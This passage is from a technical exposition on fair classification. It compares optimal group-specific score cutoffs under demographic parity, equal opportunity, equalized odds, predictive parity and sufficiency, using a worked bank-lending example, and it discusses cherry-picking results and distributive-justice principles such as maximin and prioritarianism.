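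Scores in the running example are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 in group 0 and from 0.2 to 1 in group 1, so the selection rates are equal when the cutoff is 0.2 higher in group 1. With groups of equal size, the formula gives cutoffs of 0.5 + λ in group 1 and 0.5 − λ in group 0, so λ is 0.1 and the cutoffs are 0.6 and 0.4. The bank then approves half of each group. The average loan earns 0.2 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1, so utility is (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6)/2 = 0.2000 per applicant, compared with 0.2125 without a constraint.

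For equal opportunity, r_1 = 0.3 and r_0 = 0.2. A cutoff of t gives a true positive rate of 1 − t²/0.64 in group 0 and (1 − t²)/0.96 in group 1. Inserting the cutoff formulas and solving numerically gives λ ≈ 0.066. False-positive parity has the same λ in this example because exchanging the groups and replacing each score p with 1 − p turns one problem into the other.

| | No constraint | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | False-positive parity |
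|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, group 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.429 | 0.438 |
| Cutoff, group 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.562 | 0.571 |
| Selection rates (group 0, group 1) | 37.5%, 62.5% | 50%, 50% | 46.4%, 54.7% | 45.3%, 53.6% |
| True positive rates | 60.9%, 78.1% | 75.0%, 66.7% | 71.3%, 71.3% | 70.0%, 70.2% |
| False positive rates | 21.9%, 39.1% | 33.3%, 25.0% | 29.8%, 30.0% | 28.7%, 28.7% |
| Utility per applicant | 0.2125 | 0.2000 | 0.2069 | 0.2069 |

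Demographic parity overcorrects the gap in error rates. Without a constraint, applicants who would repay are more likely to be approved in group 1, but under demographic parity they are more likely to be approved in group 0. Equal opportunity requires a smaller adjustment and reduces utility by less than half as much. It also brings the false positive rates within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but only because this example is symmetrical. In general, a rule that equalises one error rate can leave a large gap in the other, so equalized odds needs separate treatment.

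The 80% rule is milder than any of the three constraints. Without a constraint, group 0's selection rate is 60% of group 1's. Cutoffs of 0.439 for group 0 and 0.549 for group 1 raise this ratio to 80%. The selection rates are then 45.1% and 56.4%, and utility is 0.2087.

If the bank also has a quota, the quota and demographic parity together can determine the cutoffs. To fill a 30% quota, the bank must approve the top 30% of each group, so the cutoffs are 0.56 and 0.76. The single cutoff under the same quota was 0.66.

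### The multiplier and the price of a smaller gap

Now suppose demographic parity need only hold within a tolerance δ. If the bank raises the cutoff in group 1 from 0.5 to 0.5 + λ, it forgoes loans to a fraction λ/0.8 of the group. It would have gained between 0 and 2λ on each loan, or λ on average, so it loses λ²/0.8 = 1.25λ² per applicant in group 1. In group 0 it makes the same number of extra loans at an expected loss and loses the same amount per applicant, so overall utility per applicant falls by 1.25λ².

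The gap in selection rates is 0.25 − 2.5λ. Setting this equal to δ gives λ = 0.1 − 0.4δ, so for tolerances up to 0.25 the loss is

1.25(0.1 − 0.4δ)².

| Permitted gap δ | Cutoffs (group 0, group 1) | Loss of utility | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| 0.125 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.0031 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.0080 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.0125 | 0.10 |

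Halving the gap reduces utility by a quarter as much as closing it completely. Closing the first five percentage points reduces utility by 0.0005, and closing the last five reduces it by 0.0045, nine times as much.

The multiplier λ is the slope of this curve. At δ = 0.125 it is 0.05, so relaxing the constraint by one percentage point would gain the bank about 0.0005 per applicant. A bank with no legal constraint would also choose a gap of 12.5 points if it imposed on itself a penalty of 0.05 per unit of gap. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, it would close the gap completely, because the slope is never more than 0.1.

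Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, offer another way to see why the curve bends. They start from the unconstrained decisions and ask which ones to reverse. Reversing a decision reduces accuracy only slightly if the model's confidence in it was low, so they give each person a "bias score", which is the effect of a reversal on the gap divided by the model's confidence in the original decision. The best rule reverses the decisions with the highest bias scores. When the bank knows each applicant's group, every reversal within a group has the same effect on the selection-rate gap, so the bank begins with the applicants closest to 0.5, which amounts to moving the cutoff. The expected loss is almost zero for the first reversals, because the bank was nearly indifferent about those applicants, and rises to 0.2 each for the last ones.

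The people affected are therefore borderline cases. In the running example, demographic parity changes the decision for one applicant in eight in each group. Applicants in group 0 with scores from 0.4 to 0.5 now get a loan, and those in group 1 with scores from 0.5 to 0.6 no longer do. Chen and his co-authors cite research on university admissions in which narrowing the gender gap likewise disadvantaged applicants of borderline academic ability.

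### Ties and lotteries

Corbett-Davies and his co-authors assume that scores are distributed continuously, so almost no two people have the same score. Many real scores are discrete, such as COMPAS, which has only ten levels. With so few levels, the only pairs of cutoffs that satisfy the constraint exactly may be those that approve everyone or no one.

Suppose every applicant has a score of either 0.8 or 0.3. Half of group 1 and 30% of group 0 have the higher score. Without lotteries, a cutoff rule can approve 0%, 50% or 100% of group 1, and 0%, 30% or 100% of group 0. The bank can achieve demographic parity only by approving everyone or no one, and its utility is 0 either way.

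The bank does better if it approves everyone with a score of 0.8 and approves each group 0 applicant with a score of 0.3 with probability 2/7. It then approves 50% of both groups and earns 0.2 per applicant. In the formula, λ is 0.2, so group 0's cutoff is exactly 0.3, the score that 70% of the group has. Group 1's cutoff is 0.7, a score that nobody in the group has.

Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proved that even when scores are not continuous, the best rule is still a cutoff for each group, with a lottery if necessary among the people exactly at the cutoff. The lottery treats people with the same features and the same group differently, which some applicants will resent. It matters less when scores are finer, because fewer people are tied. Adding a tiny random number to every score makes the distribution continuous again, but it still chooses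 between tied people at random.

### More groups and more than two decisions

With more than two groups, demographic parity gives each group its own multiplier λ_a, and the cutoff in group a is 1/2 + λ_a/(2n_a). The multipliers add up to zero, so the average cutoff, weighted by group size, is still 1/2. If the running example had a third group of the same size with scores from 0.1 to 0.9, the three cutoffs would be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

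A bank may also have to satisfy constraints for several attributes at once, such as sex and race. Yang and colleagues show that the adjustment to the cutoff is then a weighted sum over the groups to which a person may belong. If the bank knows each applicant's sex and race and must equalise selection rates for each attribute separately, the cutoff for a Black woman is 1/2 plus one adjustment for race and one for sex. Equal rates by sex and by race do not guarantee equal rates for every combination of the two, so a bank that must equalise those as well has to treat each combination as a separate group.

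Someone has to decide which groups count, because no useful rule is fair to all conceivable ones. Alabdulmohsin considers requiring equal selection rates between groups, such as men and women, within every possible subset of applicants. A rule that doesn't randomise can meet this requirement only by selecting everyone or no one, unless the features carry no information about sex.

Some decisions have more than two options, such as a large loan, a small loan or none. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) find the best fair rule for predicting which of several classes a person belongs to. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule picks the most probable class. The best fair rule adds an adjustment to each class's probability and picks the class with the highest total, breaking ties at random if necessary. Under demographic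 parity, the adjustment depends only on the class and on how likely the person is to belong to each group. With two classes and known groups, comparing the totals is equivalent to comparing the score with a separate cutoff for each group. The theorem does not require continuous scores, only that some rule satisfies the constraint exactly.

### The single-standard objection

With different cutoffs, the bank treats people with the same score differently. Under demographic parity in the running example, it approves an applicant from group 0 with a score of 0.45 and rejects one from group 1 with a score of 0.55, although the second is more likely to repay. A quarter of each group has a score between 0.4 and 0.6, and for these people the decision depends entirely on group membership. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors regard this unequal treatment as the main drawback of such constraints apart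 from lost utility. With race-specific cutoffs, for example, a court may release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. Such rules also raise legal problems, which a later section discusses.

The objection rests on a statistical argument about infra-marginality, a term from the economics of discrimination. In that literature, a decision maker is prejudiced if they apply a stricter cutoff to one group, so the evidence of prejudice is how they treat marginal applicants, those right at the cutoff. Selection rates and error rates also count infra-marginal applicants, who are far from it. These rates depend on each group's score distribution as well as on the cutoff, so they are a poor guide to whether the cutoffs differ.

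In the running example, the rates can mislead in both directions. With a single cutoff, group 1 has the higher false positive rate, which looks like favouritism towards it. With cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6, the selection rates are identical, which looks neutral, although the bank holds group 1 to a much higher cutoff. Researchers who study human judges or loan officers cannot see the cutoffs and have to infer them from such rates. With an algorithm, anyone with access to the rule can read the cutoffs directly.

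In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and his co-authors found that a single cutoff that detains 30% of all defendants would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not later commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. They attribute these gaps to different distributions of risk in the two groups, which arise partly because Black defendants were more likely to have prior arrests, a strong predictor of reoffending.

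Supporters of group-specific cutoffs can reply that a single cutoff carries any differences in the scores into the decisions, whether or not anyone should have to bear them. Some of these differences come from the information the decision maker has. Suppose the bank in the running example had no useful data about the members of group 0 and gave each of them a score of 0.4. The score would still be calibrated because 40% of the group would repay, but a single cutoff of 0.5 would reject the entire group, including those who would repay.

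Corbett-Davies and his co-authors make the same point with a malicious decision maker who wants to release all white defendants. In both racial groups, 20% reoffend. The decision maker sorts Black defendants into risk levels of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores what is known about individual white defendants and labels them all 20%. With a cutoff of 30% for everyone, the court detains some Black defendants and no white ones, even though the scores are calibrated. They compare this with redlining, in which lenders judge applicants by their neighbourhood in order to reject creditworthy minority applicants. Carelessness can produce the same result, so someone has to check how the scores were made as well as whether the cutoff is uniform.

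Even when scores are accurate, people can disagree about who should be treated alike. A single cutoff gives the same decision to people with the same score, which is all the bank knows about them, while equal opportunity gives the same chance of a loan to people who would repay, whichever group they belong to. In the running example, the single cutoff gives people who would repay a 78% chance of a loan in group 1 but only a 61% chance in group 0. The infra-marginality argument shows that this gap is not evidence of a stricter standard for group 0, but it does not show that the gap is acceptable. A supporter of equal opportunity may object to the gap itself, even if prejudice did not cause it.

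Better information reduces the conflict over error rates. Perfect prediction would eliminate it, but the conflict over demographic parity would remain. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors therefore recommend collecting more data. They also recommend making errors less harmful, for instance by supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. They accept departures from a single cutoff when the aim is to choose a good group rather than good individuals, as when a university wants a class with varied backgrounds. An applicant's value then depends on who else is admitted, so utility is no longer a sum over individuals.

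## Constraints that can require other rules: equalized odds, predictive parity and sufficiency

The bank can always maximise its utility with one score cutoff per group under demographic parity, equal opportunity or false-positive parity, but under equalized odds, predictive parity or sufficiency, this depends on the groups' scores. The best rule under these last three constraints may involve deciding some applications at random, or rejecting people with high scores while approving members of the same group with lower ones.

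### Equalized odds and the ROC curve

With two groups, the bank chooses two cutoffs, and equalized odds requires them to satisfy two equalities. Usually only a few pairs of cutoffs satisfy both, and these may give the bank low utility.

Hardt and colleagues solved the problem with ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curves. A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate as the cutoff falls. It starts at (0, 0), where the bank rejects everyone, and ends at (1, 1), where it approves everyone. If the bank ignores the score and approves people by lottery, the result lies on the diagonal between these points. If the bank uses only cutoffs, it can satisfy equalized odds only where the groups' curves meet.

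If the bank tosses a coin to decide which of two cutoffs to apply, its two rates are averages of the rates at those cutoffs, so the rule lies on the straight line between the cutoffs' points on the curve. The bank can therefore reach every point between the curve and the diagonal, a region known as the convex hull of the curve. Under equalized odds, it can choose any point that lies in every group's region. The best choice is always on the upper edge of this shared area, which at each false positive rate is the lowest of the groups' curves. A group whose curve passes through the chosen point needs only one cutoff. For a group whose curve runs above the point, the bank can use two cutoffs, approving everyone above the higher one, rejecting everyone below the lower one and tossing a biased coin for people in between.

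In the running example, the curves cross where the cutoffs are 0.433 for group 0 and 0.567 for group 1. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 70.7% and a false positive rate of 29.3%. Half of all applicants would repay, and a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, so the bank's utility is half the difference between these two rates. Along the lower curve, this difference is largest at the crossing. The bank therefore needs no lottery and earns 0.2069 per applicant, almost the same as under equal opportunity alone.

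Now suppose a default costs 3 instead of 1. Without a constraint, the bank would use a cutoff of 0.75 and earn 0.081 per applicant. At the crossing it would lose 0.086. The best it can do under equalized odds is earn 0.042, with a false positive rate of 7.4% and a true positive rate of 30.6%. This point lies on group 0's curve, at a cutoff of 0.667, but below group 1's curve. At the same false positive rate, the bank could approve 40.4% of the group 1 applicants who would repay. To bring this down to 30.6%, it can approve a random 61% of the group 1 applicants with scores above 0.722. It could also approve everyone in group 1 with a score from 0.776 to 0.946 and reject the rest, including those with the highest scores. Both rules produce the same rates, so the bank earns the same amount from either.

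A decision maker may have only a model's yes-or-no predictions, without the scores. A rule then consists of four probabilities: for each of the two groups, the probability of approving someone the model accepts and of approving someone it rejects. Both error rates and the expected loss are linear in these probabilities, so standard software can easily find the best rule by solving a linear program with four variables. In the original running example, suppose the bank knows only which applicants score above 0.5. It does best by approving 85% of the accepted applicants in group 1, and all the accepted applicants plus 15% of the rejected ones in group 0. The true positive rate is then 66.7% and the false positive rate 33.3% in both groups. Utility is 0.1667, compared with 0.2069 when the bank has the scores.

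Equalized odds thus limits every group to the accuracy of the group for which the model predicts worst. When a default costs 3, the constraint makes decisions in group 1 less accurate without improving those in group 0. Hardt and his co-authors consider this an advantage because poor predictions reduce the decision maker's own utility, which gives it a reason to collect better data on every group.

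*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) criticises the lottery because the chance of approval jumps at each cutoff and is flat in between. An applicant who improves their score within the lottery range gains nothing, although lenders encourage people to think that a higher score is always better. The chance of approval within the lottery range can also differ between groups.

### Predictive parity

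Positive predictive value is a ratio and is not linear in the decision rule, so the exchange and multiplier arguments of the previous section do not apply directly. Baumann and colleagues handle this in two steps. They first require the positive predictive value of every group to equal a fixed number k. An approval then earns, on average, αk + β more than a rejection, so total utility depends only on how many people the bank approves. If αk + β is positive, the bank should approve as many people as it can in each group while keeping the average score of those approved at k.

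Which people these are depends on the group's base rate.

- If k is above the base rate, the bank starts with the highest scores and works down. The average score of those approved falls towards the base rate, and the bank stops when it reaches k. This is a lower-bound threshold rule.
- If k is below the base rate, the bank starts with the lowest scores and works up until the average has risen to k. This is an upper-bound threshold rule, and it rejects the best applicants.

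In the second step, the bank compares the utilities for different values of k and picks the best.

In the running example, a cutoff of t gives a positive predictive value of (t + 0.8)/2 in group 0 and (t + 1)/2 in group 1. If both groups have the same positive predictive value k, and k is at least 0.6, the cutoffs are 2k − 0.8 in group 0 and 2k − 1 in group 1. The bank's utility is then (2.25 − 2.5k)(2k − 1), which is largest at k = 0.7.

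| | No constraint | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs (group 0, group 1) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.433, 0.567 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| Selection rates | 37.5%, 62.5% | 45.9%, 54.1% | 25%, 75% |
| True positive rates | 60.9%, 78.1% | 70.7%, 70.7% | 43.8%, 87.5% |
| False positive rates | 21.9%, 39.1% | 29.3%, 29.3% | 12.5%, 56.3% |
| Positive predictive values | 65%, 75% | 61.7%, 78.3% | 70%, 70% |
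| Utility per applicant | 0.2125 | 0.2069 | 0.2000 |

Without a constraint, approved applicants in group 0 repay less often than those in group 1. To equalise these repayment rates, the bank must be stricter with group 0 and more lenient with group 1. Predictive parity therefore sets cutoffs of 0.6 for group 0 and 0.4 for group 1, the reverse of those under demographic parity, and doubles the unconstrained gap in selection rates. Demographic parity and predictive parity each cost the bank 0.0125 per applicant.

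Here the bank still prefers higher scores within each group. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, proved that this always holds when, under the unconstrained cutoff, the lowest positive predictive value of any group is at least as high as the highest base rate. The running example meets this condition because the lowest positive predictive value is 65% and the highest base rate is 60%. The condition is also met whenever every base rate is below the unconstrained cutoff, as often happens when an employer has few jobs and many applicants.

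Baumann and colleagues use three invented populations to show what can happen otherwise. A repaid loan earns 7 and a default loses 3, so the unconstrained cutoff is 0.3.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates (group 0, group 1) | 58%, 60% | 39%, 60% | 39%, 60% |
| Size of group 1 relative to group 0 | Equal | Equal | One tenth |
| Positive predictive values without a constraint | 65%, 63% | 51%, 63% | 51%, 63% |
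| Approved in group 0 under predictive parity | Above 0.27 | Above 0.44 | Above 0.37 |
| Approved in group 1 under predictive parity | Above 0.33 | Above 0.08 | Below 0.84 |
| Common positive predictive value | 64% | 60% | 56% |

Populations 2 and 3 differ only in the size of group 1. Both fail the condition of Zeng and colleagues, but the bank passes over the highest scores only in population 3, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. When group 1 is small, raising the cutoff for the large group 0 reduces the bank's utility more than lending to the wrong people in group 1. The bank therefore lowers group 1's repayment rate by rejecting its best applicants, about 12% of the group, and approving everyone else, including people who will almost certainly default. Zeng and colleagues prove that some reversal of this kind is unavoidable if the condition fails and the better-qualified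 group is small enough. They advise decision makers to check the condition first and choose another criterion if it fails.

Requiring equal false omission rates leads to a mirror-image solution. The bank fixes the share of repayers among those it rejects, then rejects as many people as possible while keeping that share. If the share is above a group's base rate, the bank rejects the applicants with the highest scores in that group.

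Even when the highest-risk members of each group are still selected first, these criteria can hurt the group they are meant to protect. Baumann and his co-authors trained a model on the Broward County data, where a positive decision means detention. They valued a correct decision at 1, a wrongful detention at −1 and the release of someone who reoffends at −10. The best unconstrained rule detains everyone with a risk above 0.15. Predictive parity raises this cutoff to 0.27 for white defendants and lowers it to 0.05 for all others, so nearly all of the others are detained. If the two penalties are swapped, the best unconstrained cutoff is 0.85, and applying it to the same scores satisfies predictive parity almost exactly. Whether a risk tool meets predictive parity, Northpointe's preferred test, therefore depends on how a court weighs the two errors as well as on the tool.

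### Sufficiency

Sufficiency requires equal false omission rates as well as predictive parity. Once the positive predictive value is fixed at k, a group's false omission rate depends only on the share of its members the bank approves, because the weighted average of the two rates must equal the group's base rate. For a given k above the base rate, a cutoff rule approves the most people possible and so produces the lowest possible false omission rate. This lowest rate usually differs between groups. The bank must then raise it in one group by approving fewer people while keeping the average score of those approved at k, which no cutoff rule can do.

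Baumann and colleagues conclude that the best rule under sufficiency leads to within-group unfairness in all but one of the groups. They state this theorem without exceptions, but in their discussion they note one, which is that the groups' lowest false omission rates may coincide at some values of k. This happens in the running example because, in both groups, the average score of approved applicants is 0.4 above that of rejected applicants, whatever the cutoff. The rule that is best under predictive parity therefore has a false omission rate of 30% in each group and satisfies sufficiency without any further loss of utility.

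This coincidence disappears if scores in group 0 run from 0.1 to 0.7 instead of from 0 to 0.8, with the same base rate of 40%. The bank now does best with a positive predictive value of 65% and a false omission rate of 35% in both groups. In group 0 it approves everyone above 0.6. In group 1, a cutoff of 0.3 gives the right positive predictive value, but only 25% of those rejected would repay. To raise this to 35%, the bank can reject one in 21 of the applicants above 0.3 at random. It refuses them loans only to make rejection as unreliable a signal in group 1 as it is in group 0. Utility is 0.150 per applicant, compared with 0.157 under predictive parity alone and 0.190 without a constraint.

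Adding groups leaves fewer pairs of rates that every group can achieve, and possibly none. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) sought the largest sets of common fairness criteria that can hold exactly at the same time.

### Meeting several criteria approximately

A decision maker who wants to meet conflicting criteria can accept small gaps in each. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, build on the ROC construction to do this, choosing a true and a false positive rate for each group instead of choosing a rule directly. For predictive parity, they require every group's positive predictive value to lie within a band around a fixed number. They solve a linear program to find the best rates for each position of the band, and search over positions. They then shift the cutoffs and randomise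 some decisions to produce the chosen rates.

Jiang and Dobriban tested the method on demographic parity, equal opportunity, false-positive parity and predictive parity together, with a tolerance of five percentage points for each. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on the COMPAS data, with two groups, and from 79% to 69% on US census income data, with five groups. The gap in positive predictive values averaged seven points, slightly over the target. The method itself caused very little of the lost accuracy, since the best rule chosen with knowledge of the test data reached only 62% and 69%. A method that aimed at demographic parity alone lost one point of accuracy on each dataset.

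The gap in false omission rates, which were not constrained, rose from 3 to 15 points on the COMPAS data and from 8 to 23 on the census data. Requiring equal opportunity, predictive parity and equal false omission rates instead, each within ten points, reduced accuracy on the census data from 78% to 57% and brought the gap in selection rates to 48 points.

### Within-group unfairness and the case against optimisation

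In *Cherry on the Cake*, Favier and Calders (2025) make a broader critique of within-group unfairness and reject the view that fairness is an optimisation problem. Their example is a college that must admit men and women with equal positive predictive values, meaning that the same share of each admitted group must be good students. The share is lower among the admitted men. The college could equalise the shares by lowering its cutoff for women and admitting many more of them. Instead, its overworked staff propose admitting a handful of women who are sure to drop out, which takes less work. Favier and Calders prove that a well-meaning optimiser can end up cherry-picking in the same way, although most people assume that cherry-picking takes bad intentions.

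Their results depend on how a group's fairness statistic responds to two kinds of correct decision, approving people with Y = 1 and rejecting people with Y = 0. If increases in the two never both raise the statistic, at least one optimal rule prefers higher scores within each group, under any sensible measure of performance. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and false-positive parity meet this condition. If increases in both always raise the statistic, as with positive predictive value or accuracy, there is in general some division of the population into groups, and some measure of performance, for which every optimal rule cherry-picks.

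The multiplier argument shows why predictive parity can require an upper-bound threshold while equal opportunity, false-positive parity and demographic parity cannot. The bank approves an applicant if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for widening the gap. Both are linear in the score, so an upper-bound threshold is best only if it is worthwhile to approve someone certain to default and not someone certain to repay. Equal opportunity cannot make approving the defaulter worthwhile, because doing so does not affect the true positive rate, and false-positive parity cannot make approving the repayer a loss, because doing so does not affect the false positive rate. Demographic parity imposes the same penalty on everyone in a group, so it leaves their order unchanged. Under predictive parity, however, approving a defaulter lowers the group's positive predictive value and approving a repayer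 raises it. If the constraint puts enough weight on lowering that value, the bank will prefer the defaulter.

Equal accuracy carries the same risk, even though it is a linear constraint. Suppose everyone in a large group 0 has a score of 0.6. The bank approves them all and is right 60% of the time. A small group 1 has 50 applicants with a score of 0.9 and 50 with a score of 0.7. A repaid loan earns 4 and a default loses 1, so the bank would like to approve all 100, which would make it right 80% of the time. To lower its accuracy to 60%, it could reject all 50 applicants with a score of 0.7 and forgo 125 in expected profit. It could instead reject 25 of the applicants with a score of 0.9, which lowers accuracy by the same amount but forgoes only 87.5.

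The theorem shows only that bad cases exist for specially chosen groups and measures of performance, which is less than the subtitle suggests. Favier and Calders say that optimal rules do not always cherry-pick and that nobody yet knows how often they do in practice. They expect cherry-picking to be common because models often perform worse for minorities. Their numerical version of the college example uses immediate utility, and its best rule admits no women. The third population of Baumann and colleagues is stronger evidence, because a lender with an ordinary profit function cherry-picks there.

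An obvious remedy is to require that higher scores be preferred within each group and to optimise subject to that as well. The cost varies widely:

- In the running example it is zero, under both equalized odds and predictive parity.
- In population 3, the distributions imply that the bank earns about 1.54 per applicant without a constraint, 1.43 under predictive parity and 1.39 with the extra requirement.
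- In the equalized-odds example where a default costs 3, the only useful pair of cutoffs loses money. The bank would stop lending, and its utility would fall from 0.042 to zero.

Wilms and Heitz point out that a search limited to lower-bound rules can therefore miss better trade-offs. They also show that upper-bound thresholds can arise when fairness is measured by the utility of the people affected by the decisions, which the next section covers.

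This remedy is itself a constraint, so cherry-picking does not show that fairness cannot be an optimisation problem. The fault lies mainly in predictive parity, which permits the college's scheme whether it comes from an algorithm or from the staff. Giving up optimisation would not forbid the scheme. Favier and Calders recommend building well-calibrated scores and then adjusting the decisions openly. As they emphasise, this procedure yields the optimal rule for the three criteria that pass their test. Their warning applies most strongly when the fairness requirement is part of the model's training. The model may then give worse candidates higher scores, and a cutoff on those scores will look orderly but hide the cherry-picking.

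Restoring the order within groups does not make predictive parity attractive either. In population 3, the bank would then approve everyone in group 1, however likely they are to default, and hold the disadvantaged group 0 to a cutoff of 0.44. In his dissertation *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), Baumann cites cases in which a constraint meant to increase fairness leaves some subgroups much worse off, and questions whether such constraints are appropriate at all.

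## Whose utility counts: decision subjects, social welfare and fairness as part of the objective

In the problem solved so far, the bank maximises its own utility, and applicants matter only through the constraint. The constraint is defined in terms of approvals or errors, not what anyone gains or loses. A loan helps a customer who repays it, but a customer who defaults can end up with debts and a damaged credit record.

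### Decision-subject utility

Baumann, Hertweck, Loi and Heitz (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, use a second set of four utilities for the applicants. The decision-subject utility v_ij is the benefit or harm to a person who receives decision i and has outcome j. These utilities can take any values, whereas the bank's had to be set so that it preferred lending to repayers and refusing defaulters. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, count only what a person gains or loses through the decision, not how well off the person is overall.

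A fairness criterion then requires the average benefit to be the same in every group. The average can cover the whole group, only the members with a certain outcome, or only those who received a certain decision. Wilms and Heitz show which choices produce the familiar statistics:

| Statistic | v00 | v01 | v10 | v11 | Average over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Everyone in the group |
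| True positive rate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Members with Y = 1 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Members with Y = 0 |
| Positive predictive value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Members approved |
| False omission rate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Members rejected |

The table shows the assumptions behind each criterion. Under demographic parity, a loan is worth the same to someone who will default as to someone who will repay. The same is true under equal opportunity, but only people who would repay have a claim to equal treatment. Under predictive parity, a loan is worth 1 to a borrower who repays and nothing to one who defaults, and the comparison excludes people without a loan.

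Hertweck and her co-authors turn these assumptions into questions for a system's designers. The designers must decide what the decision maker gains, what the people affected gain, which groups to compare, which members have a claim to equal consideration, what pattern of benefits would be just, and how much utility to give up to achieve it. Their answers may lead to a criterion not in the table.

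### Why the best trade-offs use thresholds

With general benefits, an applicant with score p gains α′p + β′ from being approved instead of rejected, where α′ = v11 − v10 + v00 − v01 and β′ = v10 − v00. This has the same form as the bank's gain, αp + β. Wilms and Heitz combine the group averages into a single fairness score, such as the difference between them. They prove that every rule on the Pareto frontier between that fairness score and the bank's utility applies one threshold to the scores in each group, though the threshold may be an upper bound. The result covers partial as well as complete fairness.

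The proof extends the exchange argument for false-positive parity. Within one group, the bank changes its decisions at two different scores, in proportions that leave the group's total benefit the same. Whether it profits depends on the ratio

(αp + β)/(α′p + β′),

which is its gain per unit of benefit to applicants. If approval benefits everyone, whatever their outcome, this ratio rises with the score. The bank then profits by replacing lower-scoring applicants with higher-scoring ones until it has a lower-bound threshold rule. The other cases also end in a threshold rule. If a rule on the frontier did not use a threshold in some group, the bank could therefore switch to one there, keep the group's benefit and the fairness score unchanged, and earn more. That contradicts the rule's place on the frontier.

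An exception occurs when the applicants' gain is proportional to the bank's. The ratio of the two gains is then constant, so exchanges produce no gain and other rules can do as well as a threshold.

When the average covers the whole group, upper-bound thresholds can appear only if the applicants' gain is zero at some score between 0 and 1, that is, if −β′/α′ lies in that range. This requires approval to help people with one outcome and harm people with the other.

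Wilms and Heitz illustrate the condition with a medical treatment. The treatment saves patients who have a disease (a benefit of 1) and causes severe side effects in those who do not (a benefit of −1), while untreated patients have a benefit of 0. A patient therefore expects to gain from treatment only if their probability of disease is above 0.5. The decision maker gains 1 from each correct treatment and loses only 0.5 from each mistaken one, so without a fairness requirement it treats everyone whose probability of disease is above 0.33.

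In the simulated population, group 1 has the higher average probability of disease and so benefits more. As the fairness requirement tightens, the decision maker first raises the cutoff in group 0 and lowers it in group 1, which makes treatment less beneficial for that group. By the time the difference in average benefit falls to 0.18, the decision maker treats everyone in group 1. To reduce the difference further, the decision maker stops treating the members of group 1 who are most likely to be ill.

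The decision maker prefers this to withholding treatment from patients with low probabilities because equality caps group 1's total benefit. Each patient with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.8 to that total and 0.85 to the decision maker's utility, while each patient with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.2 and 0.4. Treating 400 of the second instead of 100 of the first keeps the benefit from these patients at 80 and raises the decision maker's utility from 85 to 160.

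The theorem allows only one fairness score. Equalized odds and sufficiency each fix two statistics per group, so an exchange between two scores can keep one constant and change the other. The theorem also allows benefits to differ between groups, but not between individuals in the same group.

### Principles other than equality

Equality of benefit is only one theory of just distribution. Maximin, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls, scores a rule by the benefit of the worst-off group. Prioritarianism adds up the benefits of all groups but gives more weight to those who have less. Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach a minimum. Each principle yields a score that depends only on the groups' average benefits, so the frontier theorem applies to all of them.

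The differences are large in the running example, where scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 in group 0 and from 0.2 to 1 in group 1. Suppose, as in the treatment example, that a repaid loan gives the bank and the borrower a utility of 1 each, while a default gives the bank −0.5 and the borrower −1. For each principle, the table shows the best rule for the bank among those that fully satisfy the principle.

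| Principle | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 | Average benefit (group 0, group 1) | Bank's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.33 | Above 0.33 | 0.078, 0.278 | 0.310 |
| Equality | Above 0.43 | Below 0.92 | 0.106, 0.106 | 0.250 |
| Maximin | Above 0.50 | Above 0.33 | 0.113, 0.278 | 0.297 |
| Prioritarianism | Above 0.50 | Above 0.50 | 0.113, 0.313 | 0.284 |
| Sufficientarianism (minimum 0.1) | Above 0.40 | Above 0.33 | 0.100, 0.278 | 0.308 |

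Equality reduces the bank's utility the most and helps group 0 less than maximin does. It raises group 0's benefit by 0.03 and lowers group 1's by 0.17, partly because the bank refuses the safest tenth of group 1. If the bank had considered only lower-bound rules, equality would have cut its utility to 0.152.

Maximin helps group 0 by lending to fewer of its members. Loans to applicants with scores between 0.33 and 0.5 are profitable for the bank but harm the borrowers on average, so refusing them raises the group's average benefit. The share of group 0 approved falls from 58% to 38%, which is a worse result by the standard of demographic parity. The refused applicants might also think it worse, since they asked for the loan. The conclusion that maximin helps group 0 depends on assuming that a default harms a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps.

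The scores also measure only the effects of the decision, so a prosperous group that gains little from loans because it has other sources of credit would count as the worst-off. Maximin would then direct the bank's efforts towards that group.

### Do constraints help the groups they are meant to protect?

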